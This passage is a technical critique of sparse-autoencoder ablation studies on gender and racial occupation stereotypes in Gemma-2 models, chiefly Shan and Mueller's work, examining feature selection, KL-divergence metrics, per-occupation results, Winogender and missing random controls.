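Splitting also affects which features a researcher selects. If several features share one signal, each carries only part of it and scores lower, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows for a method based on the model's weights. Some may then miss the cut-off. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared the 100 top-ranked features in Gemma-2-2B with sets in which they replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks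 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets changed the model's behaviour more effectively. The study used statistical scores, not attribution, but any fixed cut-off could lead a researcher to remove a split "female" signal for some occupations and leave it in place for others.

A small dictionary can cause the opposite error. If a model had separate associations for nurses, dietitians and hairdressers, a dictionary with too few features to represent each one separately might combine them into one broad feature, which would look like a general marker.

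Bussmann and colleagues reduced these problems by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few thousand features must reconstruct the activation on their own. This keeps broad features from becoming narrower. In Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features per token, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The nested dictionaries were also better at separating gender from profession in a test where the two were correlated. A simpler precaution is to repeat the ablation with dictionaries of several sizes, because a pattern that appears in only one may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

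### Backup pathways

An ablation can also fail to show an effect because another part of the model compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a seven-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one case, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. The compensation was usually only partial, but it means ablation can underestimate how much a model normally relies on a component.

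Neighbouring layers also adjust to each other in an unmodified model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and the correction is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is stronger. If an ablation weakens one layer's "female" signal, the next layer may therefore subtract less of it, which would offset some of the change.

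*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways a cause can go unnoticed. In the first, a backup becomes active only when the main pathway fails, as in the Hydra effect. In the second, two components are each enough to produce the answer, so removing either one alone doesn't change it. Researchers had already observed the first in large language models, but Mueller did not know of a clear case of the second.

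Backups could make either hypothesis look wrong. Removing a general marker that has a good backup would have little effect on any occupation, and if the backup worked for only some occupations, the marker would look occupation-specific. Mueller recommends activating a feature where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. For example, a researcher could activate a supposed "female" feature while the model labels engineers, sheriffs and carpenters. If the feature is a general marker, the labels for all three should move towards "Female", even if a backup hides the effect of removing it.

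### When features for words pass for a concept

A debiasing experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how an ablation can succeed without removing a general concept. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training biographies, taken from Bias in Bios, included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could do well by relying on gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

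Their technique, SHIFT, uses attribution scores to find the features the classifier depends on. A person then looks at the texts on which each feature is active and ablates the features that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues found 67 features this way and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%.

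Critics repeated the experiment and found that much simpler changes worked nearly as well or better. Ten of the 55 features were in the layer of word vectors at the model's input. The model has not yet combined any words at that point, so these features can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she".

| Change to the classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
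| SHIFT: all 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 input-layer features ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the training texts | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and occupation, such as male nurses, the classifier gets wrong most often. The version with pronouns and titles deleted also used an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. On their layer, its accuracy was 86.5%.

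The critics thought the task was too easy to show whether SHIFT works, but they did not object to SHIFT itself. The task is also a weak test of general markers because removing features for "she" and "he" gives much the same result as removing a concept of gender. Those features would be of no use on a bare list of occupations, which contains no pronouns.

Suppose a researcher searches a list of 41 occupations for features and finds 41 features, each active on a single word such as "nurse" or "sheriff" and pushing the model towards that job's stereotype. Ablating all 41 features would weaken the stereotypes across the whole list, just as removing a general marker would.

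### Testing on held-out occupations

A more decisive test is to look for features on some occupations and measure the effect of ablating them on others. Mueller recommends this kind of check for interpretability research in general, with held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways. For occupations it could work as follows:

1. Divide the occupations into two groups with a similar range of stereotypes, and keep closely related jobs, such as nurse and dietitian, in the same group.
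2. Find the features with the largest effects on the log-odds, using only the first group.
3. Ablate them and measure the log-odds for the second group, along with accuracy on names.
4. Ablate an equal number of randomly chosen features of similar activity for comparison.
5. Repeat with other divisions and other dictionary sizes.

In the toy example, a researcher might use nurse and engineer to find the features, then remove those features and test the model on cashier and sheriff. If the model has only a general marker, the scores for these held-out occupations go from −1 and +3 to zero. If it has only separate associations, the scores don't change. In the mixed model, they become +0.5 and +1.

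With more occupations, a researcher could fit a line to the held-out scores:

score after = *b* × score before + *c*

A slope *b* close to 0 means that the ablation removed most of the stereotype from occupations not used to fit it, while a slope close to 1 means that it removed almost none. The constant *c* accounts for any shift that is the same for every occupation, so a shift like the one that flipped cashier would not look like an occupation-specific effect. Occupations that fall far from the line may have associations of their own.

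If the ablation weakened stereotypes about unrelated jobs that weren't used in the search, separate associations could hardly explain the result. If those stereotypes didn't weaken, the model might store its stereotypes job by job, but absorption or a backup could produce the same result. A researcher could check for absorption by repeating the test with a direction calculated directly from the model's activations, without an SAE.

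Ablating features found on names is already a partial version of this test, because those features were selected without using occupations. If the ablation reduced the log-odds for all occupations by the same proportion, that would be strong evidence of a general marker shared with recognition. If it had little effect, the model could still use a general marker for occupations, one that names don't activate, and only a search on occupations would find it.

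## What did the main ablation experiment find?

Shan and Mueller wanted to know whether a developer could remove a model's stereotypes about occupations without damaging its ability to recognize groups from names. That mainly tests whether the two rely on the same parts of the model. They later broke the results down by occupation, and used that breakdown to draw conclusions about whether stereotypes are stored separately for each occupation or through general markers of race and gender.

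Shan and Mueller ran the ablations on Gemma-2-9B-IT and the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT. "IT" stands for instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained the models further to follow instructions. The larger model gave the expected race for 94.9% of names and the smaller one for only 61.8%. They concentrated on the larger model because it is hard to study how a model does something it does badly. The results below are for the larger model.

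### Names, occupations and prompts

The experiment used 400 first names, 50 for each combination of two genders and four racial labels. The Black, White and Hispanic names came from an existing dataset. Shan and Mueller assembled the Asian names, starting from names that a public dataset links to Asian people with a probability above 0.7.

Most of the 41 occupations came from WinoBias, a set of test sentences introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018). WinoBias covers 40 occupations and gives the percentage of US workers in each who are women, from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. "Engineer" is not one of the 40, so Shan and Mueller must have added it. "Sewer" is, meaning a person who sews, but a model given the word in a bare list could interpret it as a drain.

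The model labelled both the names and the occupations by race and by gender. In the education task, it chose among five levels, from high school to a doctorate.

The prompts follow a format from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, a measure of how quickly people pair groups with other concepts. When a question in a standard bias test didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But when Bai and colleagues gave it 16 words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. The format therefore brings out associations that a model's safety training may otherwise hide.

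In Shan and Mueller's version, each prompt lists eight names or occupations. One list was developer, sheriff, editor, nurse, designer, sewer, attendant and analyst. For gender, the model has to "pick one of — Male, or Female — and write it AFTER the word", with one pair on each line and no other text. The results in this section come from prompts with this order, but there is also a reversed version in which the model writes the label before the word.

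Each name appeared in four prompts per task and each occupation in eight, always with a different mix of other words. This gave 1,600 labels for each name task but only 328 for each occupation task. The model always output its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt would have given the same answer. If "cook" got "Male" in one prompt and "Female" in another, the difference must have come from the rest of the list, including the labels the model had already written.

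### Which features they removed

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from *Gemma Scope*, a collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. It covers all 42 layers of the base version of Gemma-2-9B but only three layers of the instruction-tuned version. Shan and Mueller intervened at every other layer, so they must have used mostly SAEs trained on the base model. This is probably a minor problem, because when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with reconstructions from each kind of SAE, the base-model SAEs harmed its predictions only slightly more than the instruction-tuned ones did.

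Shan and Mueller recorded the features that were active on the last token before the hyphen, such as the end of "nurse" in "nurse - Female". They calculated an attribution score and a correlation score for each feature, as described in the previous section, and ranked the features by the size of each score, ignoring its sign. From the top 100 in each layer they made four sets to ablate:

- **Attribution:** the 100 features with the largest attribution scores.
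- **Correlation:** the 100 features with the largest correlation scores.
- **Intersection:** the features on both lists.
- **Non-overlap:** the features on the attribution list but not on the correlation list.

The first two sets contain about 2,100 features each, with 100 in every other layer. The attribution list accounted for 75–85% of the total attribution in most layers, and doubling its length would have added only 5–10 percentage points. In the first layer, the list accounted for only about 30%.

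Shan and Mueller ablated each set on that same token before the hyphen, while the model was choosing the label. They tested the effect on both names and occupations.

### How they measured the skew

Names in the dataset have an expected label, so Shan and Mueller could calculate the model's accuracy. Occupations don't have a correct gender or race. For these they measured how far the model's labels were from an even split, using the **KL divergence**:

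KL(*P* ‖ *R*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × log (*P*(*c*) / *R*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of an occupation's labels that went to group *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the group's share in the reference distribution, which is ½ for each gender and ¼ for each race. Shan and Mueller calculated the divergence for each occupation and averaged the results.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but it must be 2. One table divides each score by its highest possible value, which leaves the gender score at 0.686 and halves the race score from 0.910 to 0.455. The maximum is therefore 1 for gender and 2 for race, as it is when scores are measured in bits.

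Eight labels per occupation allow only a few possible scores for gender:

| Split of the eight labels | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.05 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.19 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.46 |
| 8 and 0 | 1 |

When all eight of an occupation's labels agree, changing one lowers its score by more than half, while going from a 6–2 split to a 5–3 split barely changes the score. The unmodified model could average 0.686 only if at least 18 of the 41 occupations got the same gender label every time.

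An occupation's race score is 2 if all eight labels are the same and 1 if two groups get four each, so the average of 0.910 is a substantial skew. The skew was within occupations, because the model used the four labels fairly evenly overall (28% White, 27% Black, 27% Hispanic and 19% Asian).

This measure doesn't record which group the labels favour, so an occupation that went from eight "Male" labels to eight "Female" ones would keep a score of 1. Even a model with no stereotypes would score above zero, because eight labels drawn at random rarely split evenly. Its scores would average about 0.10 for gender and 0.32 for race.

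### Effects on names and occupations

The table lists name accuracy first, then the average KL divergence for occupations. Successful debiasing would lower the divergence without reducing accuracy.

| Features removed | Race features found with names | Race features found with occupations | Gender features found with names | Gender features found with occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 / 0.910 | 0.949 / 0.910 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.873 / 0.686 |
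| Attribution | 0.929 / 0.599 | 0.943 / 0.700 | 0.880 / 0.644 | 0.873 / 0.662 |
| Correlation | 0.952 / 1.125 | 0.811 / 1.011 | 0.875 / 0.656 | 0.876 / 0.690 |
| Intersection | 0.951 / 1.784 | 0.946 / 0.911 | 0.875 / 0.688 | 0.875 / 0.693 |
| Non-overlap | 0.931 / 0.615 | 0.945 / 0.653 | 0.881 / 0.638 | 0.873 / 0.663 |

As Shan and Mueller hoped, removing the attribution features found with names reduced the race divergence. It fell by 34%, from 0.910 to 0.599, about halfway to the score for random labels. Accuracy in naming people's race fell by two percentage points. The gender divergence fell by only 6%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and accuracy rose from 0.873 to 0.880, a gain of about 11 correct labels out of 1,600.

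For both race and gender, ablating features found with names reduced the skew for occupations more than ablating features found with occupations did. This suggests some overlap between the parts of the model that label names and the parts that label occupations. But the shared features might help with any task that involves writing a label after a word, in which case they need not represent race or gender.

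The correlation features gave much worse results for race. Removing those found with names raised the divergence by 24%, to 1.125. Removing those found with occupations raised it by 11% and cut accuracy on names from 0.949 to 0.811, the largest loss in the experiment. Shan and Mueller concluded that debiasing should target features that influence the biased answer, rather than every feature that carries information about a group. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that removing single features from Gemma-2-9B and two other models could increase bias as well as reduce it.

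When Shan and Mueller removed the intersection set (the features on both lists) found using race and names, the divergence nearly doubled to 1.784, which means that most occupations got a single racial label almost every time. Accuracy on names hardly changed. The increase in divergence was the oddest result, because they had expected the intersection set to represent the bias most precisely.

That result is hard to reconcile with the others in the same column. The full attribution set combines the intersection and non-overlap sets. Removing the intersection features alone raised the divergence by 0.874, and removing the non-overlap features alone lowered it by 0.295. If the two effects added up, removing both sets would have raised the divergence by about 0.58, but it fell by 0.311. A feature's effect on the racial skew therefore depends heavily on which other features are still active.

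Missing labels may explain part of the increase, because an occupation with only one or two usable labels will usually have a high divergence whatever the model has learned about it. Averaged over all tasks, the number of usable labels changed by more than a quarter for 21% of occupations after an intersection ablation, compared with about 2% after an attribution ablation.

### What the influential features respond to

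Shan and Mueller also looked at the texts that activate some of the most influential features. They describe five, all from the last third of the model's layers. Two respond to dates and numbers, two to programming code and one to technical terms in scientific writing. None has an obvious connection with gender or race, and they report that the same kinds of features were influential for both.

The researchers think the model has learned to associate formal and technical language with the supposed competence of different groups, and uses these associations when it labels occupations. This would explain why removing the features reduced stereotyping but the model could still recognize names almost as well as before.

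A more mundane possibility is that features that respond to code and numbers have high attribution scores because they help the model produce the format the prompt asks for. That format is a rigid list of words, hyphens and labels, which is more like code or a data table than ordinary prose. The feature descriptions can't show which explanation is right, because they are based on ordinary texts and not on what the features do in these prompts.

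### The education task

The education task differs from the others because occupations really do require different amounts of education. Shan and Mueller therefore compared the model's labels with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the education levels of workers in each occupation. The unmodified model's labels had a divergence of 1.692 from these figures.

Here the ranking of the two main methods reversed. Removing the attribution features raised the divergence by 75%, to 2.969, while removing the correlation features lowered it by 31%, to 1.172.

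The attribution ablation made the model write "Bachelor" far too often, which Shan and Mueller call **prior collapse**. They think the model fell back on the most common education level in its training data once it lost the features that distinguish one occupation from another. The labels for three occupations show the change:

| Occupation | Before | After removing attribution features |
|---|---|---|
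| Teacher | 75% Bachelor, 25% Master | 100% Bachelor |
| Counselor | 25% Bachelor, 75% Master | 86% Bachelor, 14% High school |
| Developer | 88% Bachelor, 12% Master | 100% Bachelor |

The correlation ablation spread the labels out instead. The labels for teachers went from mostly "Bachelor" to 50% "Master", 38% "Bachelor" and 12% "High school". Shan and Mueller regard this as a move towards the real distribution, but it is not clear that the model's knowledge improved. Workers in most occupations have a range of education levels, so merely making the labels more varied could also lower the divergence.

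Removing the attribution features found with education also affected the other tasks. It lowered the gender divergence from 0.686 to 0.619, further than removing any of the features found with gender labels did, and lowered the race divergence to 0.821. Removing the attribution features found with gender and occupations raised the education divergence to 2.266, and removing the corresponding race features raised it to 2.018.

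A reduction in gender skew can't by itself show that a feature is a gender marker if features chosen without reference to gender reduce the skew more than features chosen for gender do. Shan and Mueller conclude from these side effects that developers need a separate method for each kind of bias.

### Results for individual occupations

The main evidence on scope is the comparison between occupations. For this, Shan and Mueller used the attribution features found with names. They report these changes in divergence for the occupations that stood out:

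| Occupation | Features removed | Change in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | Gender | −0.59 |
| CEO | Gender | −0.54 |
| Supervisor | Gender | −0.54 |
| Sheriff | Race | −1.45 |
| Engineer | Race | −1.27 |
| Cashier | Race | −1.09 |
| Developer | Race | −0.99 |
| Counselor | Race | +0.16 |
| Carpenter | Race | +0.26 |
| Sewer | Race | +0.31 |
| Janitor | Race | +0.36 |

Removing the gender features left the divergence unchanged for almost all the other occupations. The three exceptions account for nearly all of the 0.042 drop in the average. Their changes add up to −1.67, or −0.041 when averaged over all 41 occupations.

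Judging by the sizes of these three changes, the 6% reduction in gender bias probably comes from about three labels out of 328. The formula gives a fall of 0.54 when an occupation goes from eight identical labels to a seven-to-one split. The 0.59 change for cook matches a move from unanimous labels to a six-to-one split, with one label missing or unusable.

According to the WinoBias figures, women make up 38% of cooks, 39% of chief executives and 44% of supervisors. All three are fairly close to an even split, so the model's labels for them may have been less certain than its labels for nurses or carpenters. A small push in the same direction for every occupation would change the least certain labels first. But the workforce figures are only a rough guide to the model's certainty, and physicians, analysts and managers have similar percentages but do not stand out in the results.

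The race ablation had larger and more varied effects. Shan and Mueller say it reduced bias for technical and professional jobs and increased it for some manual and service jobs. Cashier and counselor don't fit that description well.

The falls were also much larger than the rises. With only eight labels, a rise as small as counselor's could come from a single label moving to a different group. For example, the score rises by 0.16 if one label moves and groups of three, three and two labels become groups of four, three and one.

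The race features affected many occupations, most of them in the same direction, and not just the ones that Shan and Mueller single out. The average fell by 0.311, which is a total of about 12.8 across all 41 occupations, and the four largest falls account for only 4.8 of that. After allowing for the four rises, the other 33 occupations must have fallen by about 0.27 each on average.

### Shan and Mueller's interpretation

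The gender results hardly varied between occupations, so Shan and Mueller infer that the ablated features encode "broad demographic markers rather than profession-specific ones". Because the race results varied a good deal, they infer that the race features encode stereotypes about particular occupations, and that removing these features reduces bias but also shifts it from some jobs to others.

The paper's claims about overlap between bias and recognition rest on the name tasks. None of the gender ablations reduced accuracy on names, while the race ablations involved a sharper trade-off between reducing bias and keeping accuracy. One correlation ablation lowered accuracy to 0.811, which supports the claim that race bias is entangled with recognition. The attribution ablations give weaker support, because they reduced the racial skew by up to a third and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage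 points.

The published paper's abstract attributes demographic bias to "task-specific mechanisms rather than absolute demographic markers", which seems to conflict with the claim that gender bias uses general markers. The two statements are compatible if the model uses the same gender marker for all occupations but relies on it little to recognize names. But the features behind the occupation-by-occupation results were found with names, so this reading requires the same features to matter for both name recognition and occupational bias.

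Shan and Mueller list several limitations. They used only English prompts and ran the ablations on only one family of models. Labelling occupations is a narrow task that may not reflect how bias appears in conversations or stories. They simplified the categories to two genders and four racial groups, and their comparison with an even split reflects only one idea of fairness. SAEs don't capture everything inside a model, and ablation can have unintended effects, such as less fluent output.

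Shan and Mueller tried to extend the experiment to Meta's Llama models, but the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. They could still compare the labels that the unmodified models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 65% of occupations White and only 5% Black, while Gemma used the four labels almost evenly. So they expect their findings on gender to carry over to other models better than their findings on race. They think race may need a separate analysis for each model family.

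## Do those results show that gender is general and race occupation-specific?

When Shan and Mueller introduce the results for individual occupations, they attribute demographic associations to "profession-specific mechanisms rather than generalized stereotypes", without limiting this to race. Here, as in the abstract, they seem to deny that gender bias uses general markers. But in the discussion they write that gender bias "uses generalized markers affecting all professions uniformly". The contrast they draw between gender and race therefore depends on how well the occupation results support it.

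They had good reasons for using attribution to choose features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested ways of selecting features in four models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and antonyms. In Gemma-2-9B, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 93% of cases where removal had any effect. A regression on the feature's activity was right in only 17%, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution also had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task.

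But Guo and colleagues point out that attribution measures the effect of a particular intervention. It doesn't show whether a feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or a necessary one. Guo and colleagues also removed at most ten features at a time, while Shan and Mueller removed about 2,100.

### Gender: almost nothing changed

In the gender results, removing the features left the divergence the same for almost all occupations. Shan and Mueller take this uniformity as a sign that the features encode broad markers. But removing a general marker should weaken the stereotypes about many occupations, and removing features unrelated to gender would produce the same pattern.

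The sizes of the changes suggest that only about three of the 328 labels changed, one each for CEO, supervisor and cook. Those three occupations account for 1.67 of the 1.72 total fall in divergence across the 41 occupations. The remaining 0.05 is about what one more label would contribute by changing a 5–3 split to an even one. This estimate relies on rounded figures because Shan and Mueller don't publish the labels. It would also miss any occupation whose split reversed, because the divergence is the same whichever gender has more labels.

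The differences between the ablation methods are just as small for gender. The largest effect of any gender feature set was a fall of 0.048 in the average, which could come from as few as four labels. The increase of 0.004 after removing the correlation features found with occupations could come from a single label.

The name results are another problem for the general-marker interpretation. Shan and Mueller chose these features because they had the most influence on how the model labelled names as male or female. If the features carried a gender marker that the model needed, removing them should have made it worse at labelling names, but accuracy rose slightly.

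A general marker could still exist. Other features might carry enough of it for the model to choose the same labels, or the ablation might have made the model less certain without changing its first choice, as in the earlier example where halving every score left all four labels unchanged. That loss of certainty would appear in the log-odds but not in the labels. The experiment shows that the model's gender labels are robust to this ablation, but not whether they depend on one marker or many separate links.

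### Race: large changes with more than one explanation

The race results are too large to dismiss in the same way. The divergence for "sheriff" fell by 1.45 out of a possible 2, so at least three of its eight labels must have changed to other groups if all eight were usable. Across all occupations, divergence fell by a total of about 12.8, which means at least 24 labels changed. The features clearly influence how the model assigns racial labels to many occupations.

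It is less clear that they encode a separate stereotype for each occupation. Shan and Mueller rely on the fact that bias fell for some jobs and rose for others, but removing a single general signal can do that too when there are four labels to choose from. Suppose a model gives each label a score and picks the highest, splitting its eight answers evenly when scores tie. A general "White" signal adds 2 to the score for "White" for every occupation. The numbers are invented:

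| Occupation | Scores with the signal (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic) | Divergence | Scores without it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Janitor | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

The ablation removes the same general signal from both occupations but has opposite effects on their divergence. Engineer goes from eight "White" labels to two of each label, so its divergence falls to zero. Janitor goes from an even split between "White" and "Hispanic" to eight "Hispanic" labels, so its divergence doubles.

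The actual increases were also small. The largest was 0.36, for janitor, and changing one label can raise an occupation's divergence by as much as 0.54. The evidence that bias shifted onto manual and service jobs may therefore consist of changes in very few labels.

The contrast between race and gender could arise partly because the model was less certain about race. Before any ablation, the average divergence was 69% of the maximum for gender but 46% for race, so the model was less consistent in its racial labels. A disturbance of the same strength would probably change more racial labels than gender labels, even if the model organised both kinds of association in the same way.

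The label a model gives one occupation can also affect the labels it gives later ones. If an ablation changes the label for sheriff on the second line, the new label is part of the input when the model writes the next six. A model that tends to spread the four labels across a list might then change some of those too. Gemma's nearly equal use of the four labels is consistent with this tendency but doesn't prove it. To isolate the effect on a single occupation, a researcher could ablate only that occupation's features and keep the earlier labels fixed.

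### When less skew means more noise

A fall in divergence can also mean that the model has become less reliable. In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues note that a model that had lost all its abilities would answer at random and so show very little bias. In a milder example from their experiments, an older method that suppresses neurons reduced the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in Llama-3.2-3B from 91 percentage points to 0.25, but the share of answers that were neither rose from zero to 13%. Lin and colleagues describe this as severe damage to the model's language abilities.

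The name task rules out the extreme case for Shan and Mueller, but it is a weaker check for milder damage, because names may be much easier to label than occupations. Suppose the model favours the expected label for a name by 5 on the log-odds scale but its preferred label for an occupation by only 1. Random disturbances of up to 2 in either direction could often change the occupation's label but never the name's. A better control would use names for which the model's preference is as weak as it is for occupations.

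Shan and Mueller also measured output quality by counting valid labels and using GPT-2 Large to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Here, high perplexity mostly indicates messy formatting, such as extra hyphens or line breaks. On average, removing attribution features raised perplexity by 30%, while removing correlation features raised it by 4% and removing the intersection set left it almost unchanged.

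For the main race result, perplexity rose by only 3.4% and 93.4% of labels were valid, so a general breakdown in the output probably doesn't explain the 34% fall in racial skew. Using the attribution features found with gender and occupations raised perplexity by 70.5% and reduced the gender skew by only 3.5%. Shan and Mueller suggest that gender stereotypes about occupations depend on features "more central to the model's general competence representations". That suggestion conflicts with their conclusion that gender bias is more separate from the model's core abilities than race bias is.

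Missing labels are a larger concern for the race features found with occupations. Only 73.6% of labels there were valid on average, or about six per occupation. With fewer labels, divergence rises by chance alone. Random racial labels would have an average divergence of about 0.44 with six labels per occupation, compared with 0.32 with eight.

### Do the features represent gender or race?

Shan and Mueller describe five features that respond to dates, numbers, code and technical prose, and report that the same detectors of technical and academic content drive both racial and gender bias. If so, it is hard to see how the features could be broad gender markers in one analysis and occupation-specific racial stereotypes in the other. The results could differ because one task has two labels and the other has four.

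The descriptions may also be a poor guide to what the features do, because they come from the texts that activate each feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They tested descriptions of this kind by amplifying a feature, giving another model the description, and asking it to pick the resulting text from three options. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly about half of the time, compared with a third for guessing. It did somewhat better, at 55–57%, with descriptions based on the words a feature promotes.

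A feature that responds to scientific writing could push the model towards a particular gender or race, or it could help with the layout of the answer. The sample text for the "technical terms" feature contains three dashes with spaces around them, the same punctuation that the prompt requires between a word and its label. This is only one example, but perplexity also rose after the attribution ablations, which suggests that some of the removed features help with formatting. Shan and Mueller could test this by checking whether each feature raises the probability of one label over another or of all labels together.

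More basically, SAE features may not correspond to the model's own components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 versus 0.72). A plausible description and a successful intervention are therefore not enough to show that a feature is a real unit of the model's computation.

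Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of all the features, mostly the most common ones. One of the three was JumpReLU, the type in the Gemma Scope collection that Shan and Mueller used. An association specific to sheriffs would rarely be active in ordinary text, so an SAE might well have no feature for it. The prominence of broad features for dates and code is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores stereotypes.

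### The missing random control

Removing thousands of features could change the labels regardless of what those features represent. Similar studies commonly check for this by removing an equal number of randomly chosen features, but Shan and Mueller report no such control. When Veloso and Schütze removed random neurons in their study of gender, they found no statistically significant effect. Lin and colleagues drew 50 random sets of neurons for each kind of bias. In three of four cases, the neurons they had selected reduced bias more than the random sets did and also preserved the model's language abilities better.

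The other ablations can partly fill the gap. Removing the same number of correlation features raised the racial divergence, so removing 2,100 features does not automatically reduce it. The attribution features found with education are a closer comparison, because Shan and Mueller chose them by the same method but without race or gender labels. Removing them lowered the racial divergence by 0.089, less than a third of the 0.311 drop from removing the race features, but it reduced the gender skew more than removing the gender features did. By this rough standard, the race features have an effect specific to race, but there is no evidence that the gender features have one specific to gender.

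### Reversed prompts and a smaller model

Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment with prompts that put the label before the word, as in "Asian - editor". Every race ablation now made the model worse at labelling names and increased the racial skew for occupations. They interpret this as further evidence that race bias is entangled with recognition.

With the label first, however, the unmodified model had hardly any racial skew to remove. Its normalised race score was 0.148, or about 0.30 on the scale used above, where random labels would score about 0.32. An ablation could therefore raise the score much more than it could lower it. The researchers also changed the activations just before the hyphen again, but in this format the model has already written the label by then. The ablation can affect the word that follows and the labels on later lines, but not the label on the same line.

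If Gemma had a stable racial association for each occupation, some of the racial skew should have remained when the order was reversed, but it disappeared. Gemma's gender score also fell, from 0.686 to 0.455, but stayed far above the 0.10 expected by chance. This suggests that Gemma's gender associations are more robust than its racial ones, but not that they are more general. The difference in robustness also does not hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the order reduced the gender score from 0.761 to 0.131, while the normalised race score fell less steeply, from 0.667 to 0.414.

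In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, removing attribution features reduced the gender divergence by about 24% and the racial divergence by only 2.5–3.9%. In the larger model, removing the attribution features found with names reduced them by 6% and 34%, respectively. Shan and Mueller see the smaller model's gender result as a replication, but its gender score before any ablation was again close to chance, at 0.115. A model that ignored the occupations and wrote "Male" at random 61% of the time, as often as Gemma-2-2B did overall, would score about 0.14. The 24% reduction is a drop of only 0.028 and may not reflect any stereotype.

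### Winogender

The best evidence that the gender ablations affect stereotypes comes from a different task. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the majority gender in the occupation, so a model that relies on stereotypes tends to get them wrong. Shan and Mueller removed the features they had found by having the model label occupations as male or female:

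| Features removed | Change in gender divergence when labelling occupations | Accuracy on the 240 stereotype-defying sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.6% |
| Attribution | −3.5% | 79.6% |
| Correlation | +0.6% | 78.6% |
| Intersection | +1.0% | 78.3% |
| Non-overlap | −3.4% | 78.9% |

The overall scores imply that accuracy on the other 480 sentences barely changed, at 82–83%. The improvement was therefore concentrated where stereotypes cause errors, as it should be if the debiasing worked. After the attribution ablation, accuracy on stereotype-defying sentences rose for both genders, from 68.3% to 75.8% for male pronouns and from 70.8% to 83.3% for female ones. A simple shift towards "he" or "she" would be unlikely to improve both.

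The four results are puzzlingly similar, though. The best and worst methods differ by only about three sentences out of 240, even though two of the four slightly increased the skew when the model labelled occupations. The intersection and non-overlap sets share no features, yet removing either one produced nearly the full improvement, and removing both together (the attribution set) added very little.

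Removing either set may have eliminated most of the stereotype's influence, so that removing the other as well would add little. That would fit a general gender signal spread over many features. But removing almost any set of influential features might have the same effect, and only a random control could rule that out. Shan and Mueller also don't break the Winogender results down by occupation, so the improvement could come from many jobs or from a few.

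### What holds up

The race results show that, in Gemma-2-9B, features that influence the racial labels for names also influence those for occupations when the label comes after the word. The model can still label names well without these features. The effects varied between occupations, but this doesn't show that race stereotypes are occupation-specific, because a few general racial signals could produce the same variation.

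The occupation results give even less support to the claim that models use a general marker for gender, since they mostly show that the ablation failed to change the labels. The Winogender results give some reason to think that the ablations also weakened gender stereotypes on another task. To tell whether that effect is general or occupation-specific, researchers would need results for each occupation and a comparison with ablating random features.

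## Do other methods find one gender signal and a more scattered race signal?

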